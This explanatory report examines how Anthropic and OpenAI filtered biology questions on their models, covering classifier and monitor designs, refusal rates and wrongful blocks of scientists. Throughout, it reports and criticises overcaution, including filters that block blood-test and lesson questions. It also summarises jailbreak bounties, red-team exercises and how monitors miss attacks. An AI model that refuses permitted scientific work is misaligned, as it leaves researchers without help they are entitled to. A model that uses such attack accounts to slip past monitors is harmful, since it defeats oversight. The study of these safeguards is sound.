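Neither result measures the filter that Anthropic deployed in May. Both concern chemical weapons, while that filter covered only biological ones. Anthropic also said the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Both changes favour ordinary users, but both could make the filter easier to defeat. The challenge, however, made attacks easier than they would be in practice. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep attacking the same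 system. A real attacker would have no grader, and Anthropic might fix a weakness before the attacker could use it again.

Anthropic's tests of a release candidate, a nearly final version of the biology filter, come closer. For each test, the company counted an item as blocked if the filter stopped either the question or the model's answer:

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
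| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from testing of an early version | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public question set that stands in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |

The previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1% of the material in the third row. So the smaller filter seems to have been at least as strong against known kinds of attack.

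The fourth row is more useful for judging how the filter affected scientists. SecureBio left some clearly hazardous information out of the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic did not expect to block every question in it, because neither public question set directly covers the threats the filter was built for. The filter still blocked almost three-quarters of the virology questions or their answers. Anthropic presented this as evidence of good coverage. It is good coverage against attackers, but the same filter also applied to virologists with similar problems in the laboratory. In virology, Anthropic's limits were therefore closer to OpenAI's openly broader ones than Anthropic's description suggests.

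The result shows that the filter did not react only to questions about weapons. But the table does not give a false-positive rate for working scientists, because test questions about difficult virology are much closer to the forbidden area than a typical biologist's request about, say, plant genetics.

### Monitoring, bounties and retraining

Anthropic expected people to find ways past the filter and planned to detect and block them. Slower, more powerful classifiers would examine conversations afterwards, when they didn't need to respond within seconds. Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak through its bug bounty programme. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for others. With one example of an attack, Anthropic could have a model write many variations and train a new classifier on them. In a trial with about 16,000 prompts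 from earlier testing, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

The repair also led the filter to block more harmless questions. In the same trial, wrongful blocks on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% before the retraining to 21.5% after it. Anthropic attributed the rise to more blocking of general biology and thought that extra harmless examples could probably correct it. Without that kind of correction, retraining the filter after every new attack could make it block more and more of the subject. These figures come from an experimental classifier, and the deployed filter may have done better.

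Anthropic interpreted its own policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, and it did not promise that the filter would always hold. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this tolerable because each jailbreak might last for only a small part of a weapons project. It admitted that the protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little guidance.

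In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. Its bounty programme set participants eight harmful biology questions. The company had raised the top reward to $45,000, and more than 100 people were taking part each month. However, testers had found jailbreaks privately, and fixing them had taken longer than the company had hoped.

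Anthropic had also given the slower monitoring less priority because its results were not useful enough to act on. This matters for ordinary users too, because Anthropic had said in May that the same monitoring would show how often the filter blocked harmless requests.

### From one model to most of the range

Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model, and people who found its filter inconvenient could use Claude Sonnet 4, which did not have it. In September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ASL-3 protections, which included the filters. The new model cost the same as Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* recommended it "for all uses", so the filters now applied to the model Anthropic wanted most customers to choose.

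Anthropic said in the announcement that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by half since the launch of Claude Opus 4. If a conversation was interrupted, users could continue it with Sonnet 4, which the company considered less risky.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, one of two help pages on what to do about a block, was written for users of the apps. It suggested rewording the question, explaining their legitimate purpose, sending feedback, or switching to Sonnet 4 for the rest of the conversation. It also advised them to "be cautious with biology-related content" and to consider rephrasing requests to avoid biological or chemical topics if their application did not specifically need such information.

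Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* repeated this advice for developers who connect their own software to the model, suggesting that they write code to detect a block, automatically resend the request to Sonnet 4 and log the block. A company that built a study aid or a medical search tool on Sonnet 4.5 would therefore need to maintain a second model for questions that the filters blocked.

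According to both pages, some false positives had nothing to do with biology. The classifiers checked for disguised requests as well as dangerous ones, so they could flag encoded data, the long strings of characters that programmers use to label versions of their code, and very complicated instructions.

The advice to avoid biology is hard to reconcile with the claim, on the same pages, that the filters were not meant to block general scientific discussion or educational content. If the filters had reacted only to weapons work, people with harmless applications would have had no reason to avoid the subject. The advice made sense for a programmer whose software happened to mention biology, but it didn't help a biologist, who could only rephrase, accept an answer from the older model or ask for an exemption.

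Sending people to Sonnet 4 made the blocks less disruptive, because a blocked user could still get a real answer from a less capable model. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 4 safe enough without the new classifiers.

After Sonnet 4.5, the filters became standard on Anthropic's stronger models. By February 2026, they also covered Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 remained at ASL-2, as did Sonnet 4. Anthropic's rule was now that any model with general capabilities about equal to or greater than Claude Opus 4's would receive ASL-3 protections. It mostly applied the rule by comparing scores on automated tests. It reserved its costly trials with people for models below the frontier, where it was less obvious whether they needed ASL-3 protections.

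The rule saved effort, but it also extended the precaution of May 2025 to every model that matched Opus 4, even though Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed. As cheaper models came to match Opus 4, they were filtered too, and the unfiltered alternatives became older and weaker by comparison.

### The redesigned classifiers

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explained in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the old pair of classifiers could miss answers that look harmless without the question, because one classifier saw only the request and the other only the answer. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but increased the compute needed for filtering by half.

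The filter works in two stages to reduce the compute it needs. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The first check does not refuse requests itself, so it can raise many false alarms without affecting users.

In the final version, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula that reads the numerical signals inside Claude while the model is producing its answer. Claude has computed those signals anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It refers about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a separate classifier produces its own score. The system then combines the two:

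final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Two details of the probe's training are meant to reduce false positives. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word does not end an answer. It also gives most weight to the parts of an answer where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences, and a simpler method would teach the probe to treat that shared opening as suspicious. The weighting avoids this and heavily penalises confident false alarms.

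The redesign reduced the extra computation needed for filtering, which Anthropic put at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper. Computing overhead was therefore no longer much of a reason to leave a model unfiltered.

The gain in security is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. In about 1,700 hours of testing, participants found one serious weakness in the final version in 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. The difference between one and two is too small to show that the final version is stronger than the exchange classifier. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version with two stages but no probe, but expert testers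 outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### How often the filters refused

Anthropic's published figures up to early 2026 cover seven versions. The first three are from Sharma and colleagues and the others from Cunningham and colleagues:

| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved classifiers | CBRN | About 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic |
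| Improved classifiers | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than the model alone |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | CBRN | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | CBRN | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | CBRN | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | CBRN | 0.050% |

The prototype was designed only to stop attacks and was never a practical product. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused almost half of all requests. The breadth of the rules also seems to matter a great deal. In the next two rows, the same improved method refused several times as much when it covered all four kinds of weapon.

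None of the seven figures is labelled as the rate for Claude Opus 4 at launch. The closest is probably 0.073%, for the last version with separate classifiers. The claims in the Sonnet 4.5 announcement fit this reading, because the exchange classifier's figure of 0.038% is a tenth of 0.38% and about half of 0.073%.

The latest version refused slightly more than the two before it. The 0.050% refusal rate comes from Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, when the new system ran in the background. Anthropic called this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct if the starting point is 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample of whole conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted single queries. A conversation usually contains several queries, so the two rates are not directly comparable and the real improvement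 was probably smaller.

A rate of 0.050% means 500 refusals per million queries. Anthropic described the refused queries as harmless, and most of them probably were.

A rate of 0.050% is negligible for most users, but it is a poor guide to how often the filter refused biologists, because nearly all the queries counted were about other subjects. If one query in 200 concerned laboratory biology, and all the refusals fell on those queries, the filter would have refused one biology query in ten. The real figure could be much lower, since some refusals affected computer code and other material, or higher for a field such as virology.

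Anthropic did not publish a rate for biology alone with any of these versions. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They gave no number and did not say whether combining the two scores solved the problem. Scientists' own reports of wrongful blocks therefore became an important source of evidence.

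In May 2025 Anthropic emphasised how narrow the filters were. In the February 2026 risk report, while arguing that attackers would find it hard to get help, it called its refusal lines "quite broad" on the relevant topics. Both descriptions can be true, because a filter can affect a tiny share of all traffic and still cover much of one field.

In the same report, Anthropic explained why its filters targeted known biological weapons but did not cover all the advanced research that might help someone design a new one. It warned that covering this research could have "serious costs to society" by slowing useful work in the life sciences. It was not sure that any approach could make the risk of new weapons very low and still do more good than harm. Four months later, it released Claude Fable 5 with a far wider filter.

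## How did ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 limit biology answers?

OpenAI's limits differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI offered the public general explanations across biology but withheld practical detail on any work that could also lead to a weapon.

On 18 June 2025, a month before it launched ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI announced that its models would answer dual-use requests with "high-level insights" and leave out actionable steps and wet-lab troubleshooting (help with experiments that have gone wrong). The company wrote that this default would "intentionally err on the side of caution". It hoped that general answers would still help experts but give novices too little to act on.

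Some users had already encountered the limits because OpenAI had applied early versions of them to o3 and other models. The safeguards became a condition of release with ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI had committed not to launch a High-capability model without them.

### Three kinds of biology

To decide what to withhold, OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity specialists on a detailed account of how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They marked the steps that an attacker could not skip and where a model would help most. OpenAI then sorted biological content into categories. It considered three of them the most important:

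| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to weapons work and is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a "self-replicating biological agent" | Give no detailed, actionable help |
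| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip someone to run experiments, do computational research or acquire materials | Explain in general terms |

The middle category covers a lot of ordinary medicine. OpenAI stated in the system card that it could include work on vaccines, pharmaceuticals and other treatments. For example, growing a weakened virus for a vaccine means propagating a self-replicating agent, so a laboratory's request for help with it falls in this category even though the purpose is good.

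The published definition does not mention disease, so read literally it would cover baker's yeast and the harmless bacteria that students grow in teaching laboratories. OpenAI's full policy is not public and is presumably narrower, since the company later described its training as concerned with dangerous agents. But biologists had only the broad published wording to help them predict whether a question would be allowed.

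Risk depends more on a question's level of detail than on its subject. A question about how a virus enters a cell is low risk, but one about why a particular strain will not grow in a particular cell line is probably high risk. A scientist could easily get from the first question to the second in three messages.

OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model, filter its answers and pick out accounts for review. This kept the three safeguards consistent, but a badly drawn category would cause the same mistake in all of them. OpenAI acknowledged that experts do not fully agree on where the boundaries belong. It judged the remaining risk acceptable for release partly because its policy was conservative, which made refusing harmless questions "a more likely possibility" than letting dangerous material through.

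### The two-stage monitor

Training alone would not catch everything, so OpenAI also used a separate system to monitor all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic. At each turn of a conversation, the system could check the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI's first stage is a small, fast classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to the second stage, a reasoning model that determines where the answer belongs in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. Even a pupil's homework on cell division would therefore go to the second stage. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers of January 2026 also pair a lightweight check with a stronger one, but their first check looks for signs of danger rather than for a topic.

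When the vaccine developer asks about the failing virus culture, the model's training should lead it to answer in general terms. If it gives specific advice anyway, the reasoning model should class the answer as high-risk dual use and block it.

OpenAI published scores for both stages:

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling everyday traffic, with machine-made labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
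| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples, with labels from biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The topic classifier's low precision is fairly harmless. About 26 of every 100 conversations it sends to the second stage are not about biology, but the second stage can still allow them, so the main effect is extra computing time. Recall matters more because the second stage never checks conversations the classifier misses. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content.

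The second stage is a monitor that determines which answers users lose. OpenAI tested it on hard examples, which were successful attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. In this test, about 35% of the items the monitor flagged should have been allowed, and it missed about 16% of the items it should have flagged.

If both recall figures held for the same traffic, the two stages together would catch about 80% of restricted content (0.960 × 0.838). The real figure is probably higher, because ordinary cases are easier than the ones in the second test.

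Precision on real traffic is harder to guess. Easier cases would raise it, but the rarity of dangerous requests would lower it. OpenAI did not publish a figure for everyday biology questions, so a scientist cannot use the 0.647 to judge how likely it is that a given block was a mistake.

OpenAI wrote that it had "put safety first" by favouring recall, the share of restricted answers its monitor catches. Whether it needed to depends on what it would take to stop an attacker. Suppose a weapons project needs ten restricted answers and the monitor's misses are independent. The chance that all ten get through is about one in ten million at 80% recall and about one in 10,000 at 60%. On those assumptions, OpenAI could have accepted much lower recall and avoided blocking many honest users.

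But the misses are not independent. A universal jailbreak that works once will probably work again, so the chance of getting all ten answers is closer to the chance of getting one. Jailbreaks are therefore the main reason for high recall, and OpenAI made them the main focus of its safeguards. They are a weaker reason to block a scientist who asks a plain question about a vaccine strain.

### How well the safeguards tested

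OpenAI first measured how often the trained model gave a safe answer with the monitor switched off. It used one set of prompts from biosafety experts who had tried to get forbidden material out of a pre-release version of ChatGPT Agent, and another that resembled risky requests in real traffic. It later ran the same two sets on GPT-5, as OpenAI reported in that model's system card:

| Share of safe answers | o4-mini | ChatGPT Agent | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
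|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from expert attackers | 77.9% | 87.9% | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Prompts resembling risky traffic | 90.5% | 96.9% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

On the experts' prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from about 22% for o4-mini to 12% for ChatGPT Agent, which still left many for the monitor to catch. These scores don't measure usefulness. OpenAI counted both refusals and safe general answers as safe, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

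The experts' prompts came from a test of the whole system. OpenAI had asked 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety to get dangerous material out of the pre-release version, with early monitoring in place. They sent in 179 submissions and believed they had obtained something unsafe in 110 of them. OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk was exceeded by 16 of the 179. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the cause before launch or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

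The other 69 submissions were conversations that the testers considered safe but worth a second look. In 25 of them, the testers complained of over-refusal, meaning that the model was needlessly cautious about safe biology. Those 25 were 14% of all submissions, but this isn't the rate at which the model wrongly refused, because OpenAI had asked the testers to find dangerous answers and they reported excessive caution only when they happened to come across it. A test with biologists doing their normal jobs would have measured much better how much the limits hindered science, but OpenAI did not report one.

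Outside organisations and government institutes also tested the safeguards. OpenAI used the weaknesses they found to strengthen the system, but some risk remained that someone would find new weaknesses after the launch.

### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent, with its safeguards in place, would help people with no background in biology. After a trial run with experienced testers, it hired contractors trained in science or engineering but not in biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent, and then each took two one-hour quizzes. For one quiz they could use search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT Agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions about either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, and required long written answers.

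| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Failing to find a large effect does not normally rule one out, but p-values this close to 1 mean the results fell well short of that size. The same test in the opposite direction would give p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is fair evidence that any benefit was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations.

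Smaller benefits are still possible. If the groups were independent, the margins of error would allow a true gain of almost 15 percentage points on the abrin quiz and about 11 on the anthrax quiz, or no gain on either.

The more serious problem, which a larger study would not have fixed, is that no third group used the unprotected model. Without that comparison, the quizzes cannot show whether the safeguards removed a real advantage or the model had little to offer in an hour. OpenAI still cited the quizzes as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. An hour is too short to test that, since OpenAI itself thought an attacker would need weeks or months.

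### How safe-completion works

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later with the same taxonomy and monitor, which it did not test again. The main change was in how the model learned to answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI used for all the GPT-5 models. These included the fast gpt-5-main, which OpenAI did not list among the models the biology monitor covered.

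The older method relied on the model's guess about the user's intent, which small changes in wording could change. The researchers gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks from a distance. One sounded like an engineering exercise and the other a little more suspicious. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence.

GPT-5 declined to give the specific figures even for the innocent-sounding version. It explained what it was leaving out, pointed to the relevant safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, presented this as the better response for someone whose intentions are unclear. It is certainly safer, but a person preparing a licensed display got less help from GPT-5 than from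 o3.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model studies example answers and learns to choose between three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that stays within the safety rules, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, an answer has to do well on both. These invented numbers show what happens with a dual-use question:

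| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation with useful pointers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The model scores highest when it says as much as it can while staying within the limits. Under the older method, simply refusing a forbidden request counted as a complete success.

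OpenAI also changed how it decides which answers could assist wrongdoing. Its previous policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. The new one is based on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier" to harm. It allows general overviews that the old policy ruled out, but still forbids troubleshooting and step-by-step guidance for wrongdoing. A user who openly states a wish to hurt someone is refused even general information.

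### What the results support

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with another AI model as the grader. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is the better test of the method because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways.

GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. Its safe answers were also more helpful, as rated on a scale from 1 to 4. The experimental pair showed the same pattern, though the gain in helpfulness on dual-use prompts was small.

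The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. The experimental model with safe-completion training was as safe as its counterpart and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 was clearly safer and more helpful than o3. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's.

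People with a good record in office-type work then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. The reviewers could judge whether an answer seemed useful, but few would know whether a virologist could use it.

GPT-5's safety advantage over o3 was smaller against determined experts. OpenAI asked testers who had or were studying for PhDs to try to get weapons-related material from both models while a prototype of the monitor was running. The testers judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. When they sought the most complete answers possible, both models gave similar amounts of information, though o3 often gave slightly more.

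The evidence that GPT-5 was safer than o3 is fairly good, but the evidence that it was more helpful has a flaw that matters a lot for biologists. Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness only for answers that the grader considered safe. When o3 gave a full and useful answer that broke the policy, the answer lowered its safety score and was left out of its helpfulness average. The results therefore show that GPT-5's permitted answers were more helpful than o3's, but not that a scientist with a dual-use question got more from GPT-5. Some of the 9-point gain in safety must have come from withholding detailed answers from honest users.

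### Bans, API users and identifiers

OpenAI could ban accounts as well as block individual answers. Specialists in biological threats helped review the accounts that its automated systems flagged, and the company tried to stop banned users from returning under another name.

OpenAI tested this process by running two days of its expert testers' traffic through it. The system put every active tester in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. That is a good result for catching people who behave like attackers, but OpenAI did not report a matching test with legitimate users, such as a vaccine group asking many legitimate questions over two days.

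GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI also sold through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own software. As a result, if a study app sent a suspicious question, OpenAI could not easily tell whether the developer or one of the app's thousands of users had written it.

OpenAI recommended that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code showing which user it came from. The code can be a scrambled version of an email address, so OpenAI doesn't need to learn the user's name. OpenAI said it might cut off developers who declined to use the identifier after repeated harmful requests. It could also ask developers for proof of identity or payment details before letting them use the model. OpenAI screened biology answers even for customers with contracts under which it keeps none of their text.

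The penalties increase by steps. OpenAI explains them in its guide for developers, which still described the scheme in late 2026:

- For a user who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the whole answer until its checks are finished. If the answer fails, nothing appears.
- For a violation that OpenAI is confident about, it blocks the identifier from its models. It "cannot currently unblock" an individual identifier.
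- An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests go on, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5 altogether.

The identifier is useful to a company with many customers because one bad user need not lose everyone else their access, but the scheme is harsh on individual scientists. OpenAI tuned its monitor to accept false alarms, which makes sense when a false alarm means one lost answer. A permanent block needs much stronger evidence, and the guide includes no figures for how often the company gets these decisions wrong.

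### Is a general answer better than a refusal?

A general answer is still useful to many people. A student who asks how scientists weaken a virus for a vaccine may need only the principle. Someone planning a project in an unfamiliar field can learn which methods exist and what to read. A ban on all virology questions would leave both without an answer.

A working biologist usually knows the general principle already. The vaccine developer with the failing culture might be told that cell health, contamination and timing can all affect the yield, after already checking all three. The developer needs a diagnosis based on the details of the experiment, which is the kind of troubleshooting OpenAI set out to withhold in its June policy. The scale that Yuan and colleagues used reflects this poorly. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety education that does nothing for the task scores 2, so a model could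 gain a point without helping the developer.

A general answer can also mislead scientists. After a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere, but they could mistake a vague, fluent reply for the best the model can do and might conclude that the literature has no better answer. GPT-5 avoided this in its reply about fireworks by listing what it would not provide, and the training rewards that kind of openness. If the model does this consistently, a general answer is at worst as unhelpful as a refusal and takes longer to read. Otherwise, an honest refusal may be preferable.

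The balance changes again when software rather than a person reads the answer. Many laboratories now let a model direct a chain of programs, for instance to predict a protein's structure and then design a molecule that binds to it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole chain. A general answer may be no better, because the next program needs a specific input, such as a sequence or a setting.

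Partial answers also make the limits harder to measure. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts at three levels of risk. On the riskiest prompts, nine of the 18 leading models sometimes hedged and gave only partial help, which a count of refusals does not include. A company that replaces refusals with general answers will therefore look more permissive in such counts, even if scientists get no more of the detail they need.

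Safe-completion did not end outright blocks either. It changed what the model writes, but the monitor could still withhold the answer. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) tested models from several companies as research agents on biology tasks and found that most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had begun to reason about the task. Changing how the model responds does little for scientists whose requests are blocked before they reach it.

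OpenAI's approach was therefore less restrictive than a blanket refusal, the comparison the company preferred, but more restrictive than o3's full answers. People whose questions were too advanced for a general reply lost the most. OpenAI recognised this and promised fuller answers to vetted institutions.

### What later models kept and changed

Almost a year later, OpenAI still used the two-stage monitor, the account bans and the restriction on dual-use laboratory help. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes these safeguards for three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, all of which the company treated as High in biology. The card's examples of restricted help include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, so the rule of June 2025 was more or less unchanged.

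OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to Sol and Terra. These classifiers read signals inside the model while it writes, much as Anthropic's probe does. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI could also move a suspicious account to stricter blocking, a milder step than a ban.

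The company paid more attention to harmless questions too. It trained GPT-5.6 on the kinds of request that earlier models had wrongly refused, and it published a score for them. These figures are for the models alone, without the monitor:

| Biology test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk prompts: safe answers | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use prompts: safe answers | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
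| Harmless prompts: no needless refusal | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best safety scores but refused about 30% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% and, compared with GPT-5.5, lost one or two points in safety and gained seven in access. That trade-off looks favourable and suggests that much of the earlier caution had added little protection. But the harmless prompts concerned low-risk work, so the improvement did not help vaccine research in the restricted category.

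OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 94.8% of the restricted biology content in its test set. The test set was different from the one used in 2025, so the result is not comparable with the 2025 figure of 0.838. OpenAI did not report precision this time, so outsiders could no longer estimate how many of the monitor's blocks were mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol looked less cautious in an independent test by SecureBio. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes its set of test prompts and says that models should refuse dual-use research of concern to the public but allow it for verified researchers, a division close to OpenAI's. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Some of its answers to the other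 high-risk prompts may have been harmless and general, as OpenAI trains for.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did and refused fewer harmless ones. That claim covers all subjects, not biology in particular.

Users who are still blocked can consult OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. There, OpenAI advises biologists to focus on safety, prevention, analysis or risk reduction and to leave out procedural details that are not needed for that purpose. However, someone trying to repair a failed experiment needs to ask about those details. OpenAI asks people who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. They can also give an answer a thumbs-down, although OpenAI warned in another version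 of the page that this would not immediately lift any checks on their account.

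## Why did Claude Fable 5 launch with almost all biology blocked?

Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5 because it did not yet have a filter that could reliably tell harmless questions from dangerous ones, and it did not want to delay the release. The model came out on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic said in August that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Using a very broad filter let people in other fields use the model straight away.

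The limits on Claude Fable 5 went further than any before them. Anthropic had meant the filter on Claude Opus 4 to catch a narrow range of weapons-related biology, and OpenAI still gave the public general explanations of virology. Fable 5 often did not answer even questions about blood tests or biology lessons. An older Claude model answered them instead, and Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions.

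### Why a narrow filter no longer seemed enough

In February 2026, Anthropic warned that filtering advanced biological research could have serious downsides for society. By June, it was "no longer certain" that a narrow filter was enough. In the launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons: well-resourced attackers might use its models for very risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work.

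Anthropic's example came from gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. It asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished results, so the models could not look up the answers. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models.

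The test shows a useful skill that an attacker might also want, but this skill falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

The concern about well-resourced attackers better explains why the filter had to be broad. In 2025 Anthropic worried mainly about novices, who would need weeks of basic help. A trained attacker asks the same advanced questions as a professional researcher, so a filter that stops the attacker will probably stop the researcher too. In August Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But a state can hire its own specialists, so it is less clear how much limiting a public chatbot would slow it down.

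Anthropic blocked questions about blood tests for different reasons. Its filter was still imprecise, and the company had deliberately set it to block many requests that were probably harmless.

### What happens when the filter blocks a request

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, a blocked request goes through these steps in the company's apps:

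1. Safety classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block.
2. If a classifier fires, Fable 5 does not answer, or stops partway through its answer.
3. An Opus model runs the same request again in the same conversation. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, but by August biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.
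4. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable 5 may then block the conversation again, because the original message is still in it. Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message or send it to a less capable model.

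Developers who build Fable 5 into their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. Without it, their software receives the refusal as a normal response with a code for the reason the model stopped. Where use is billed by the token, Anthropic charges for a blocked biology request even if Fable 5 has written nothing, and charges separately for any fallback answer from Opus. It says that charging for blocked requests helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

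Anthropic promised at launch to tell users whenever a biology question went to another model. But according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, researchers were angry that some downgrades would happen without notice, and Anthropic soon dropped that plan.

The hidden limits seem to have applied to work on developing AI models, not to biology. A biologist training a model to study Alzheimer's disease could have run into both the hidden limits and the biology limits. Anthropic warned through its developer account, quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that it expected more false positives until it had improved the classifiers.

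### A weaker model instead of a refusal

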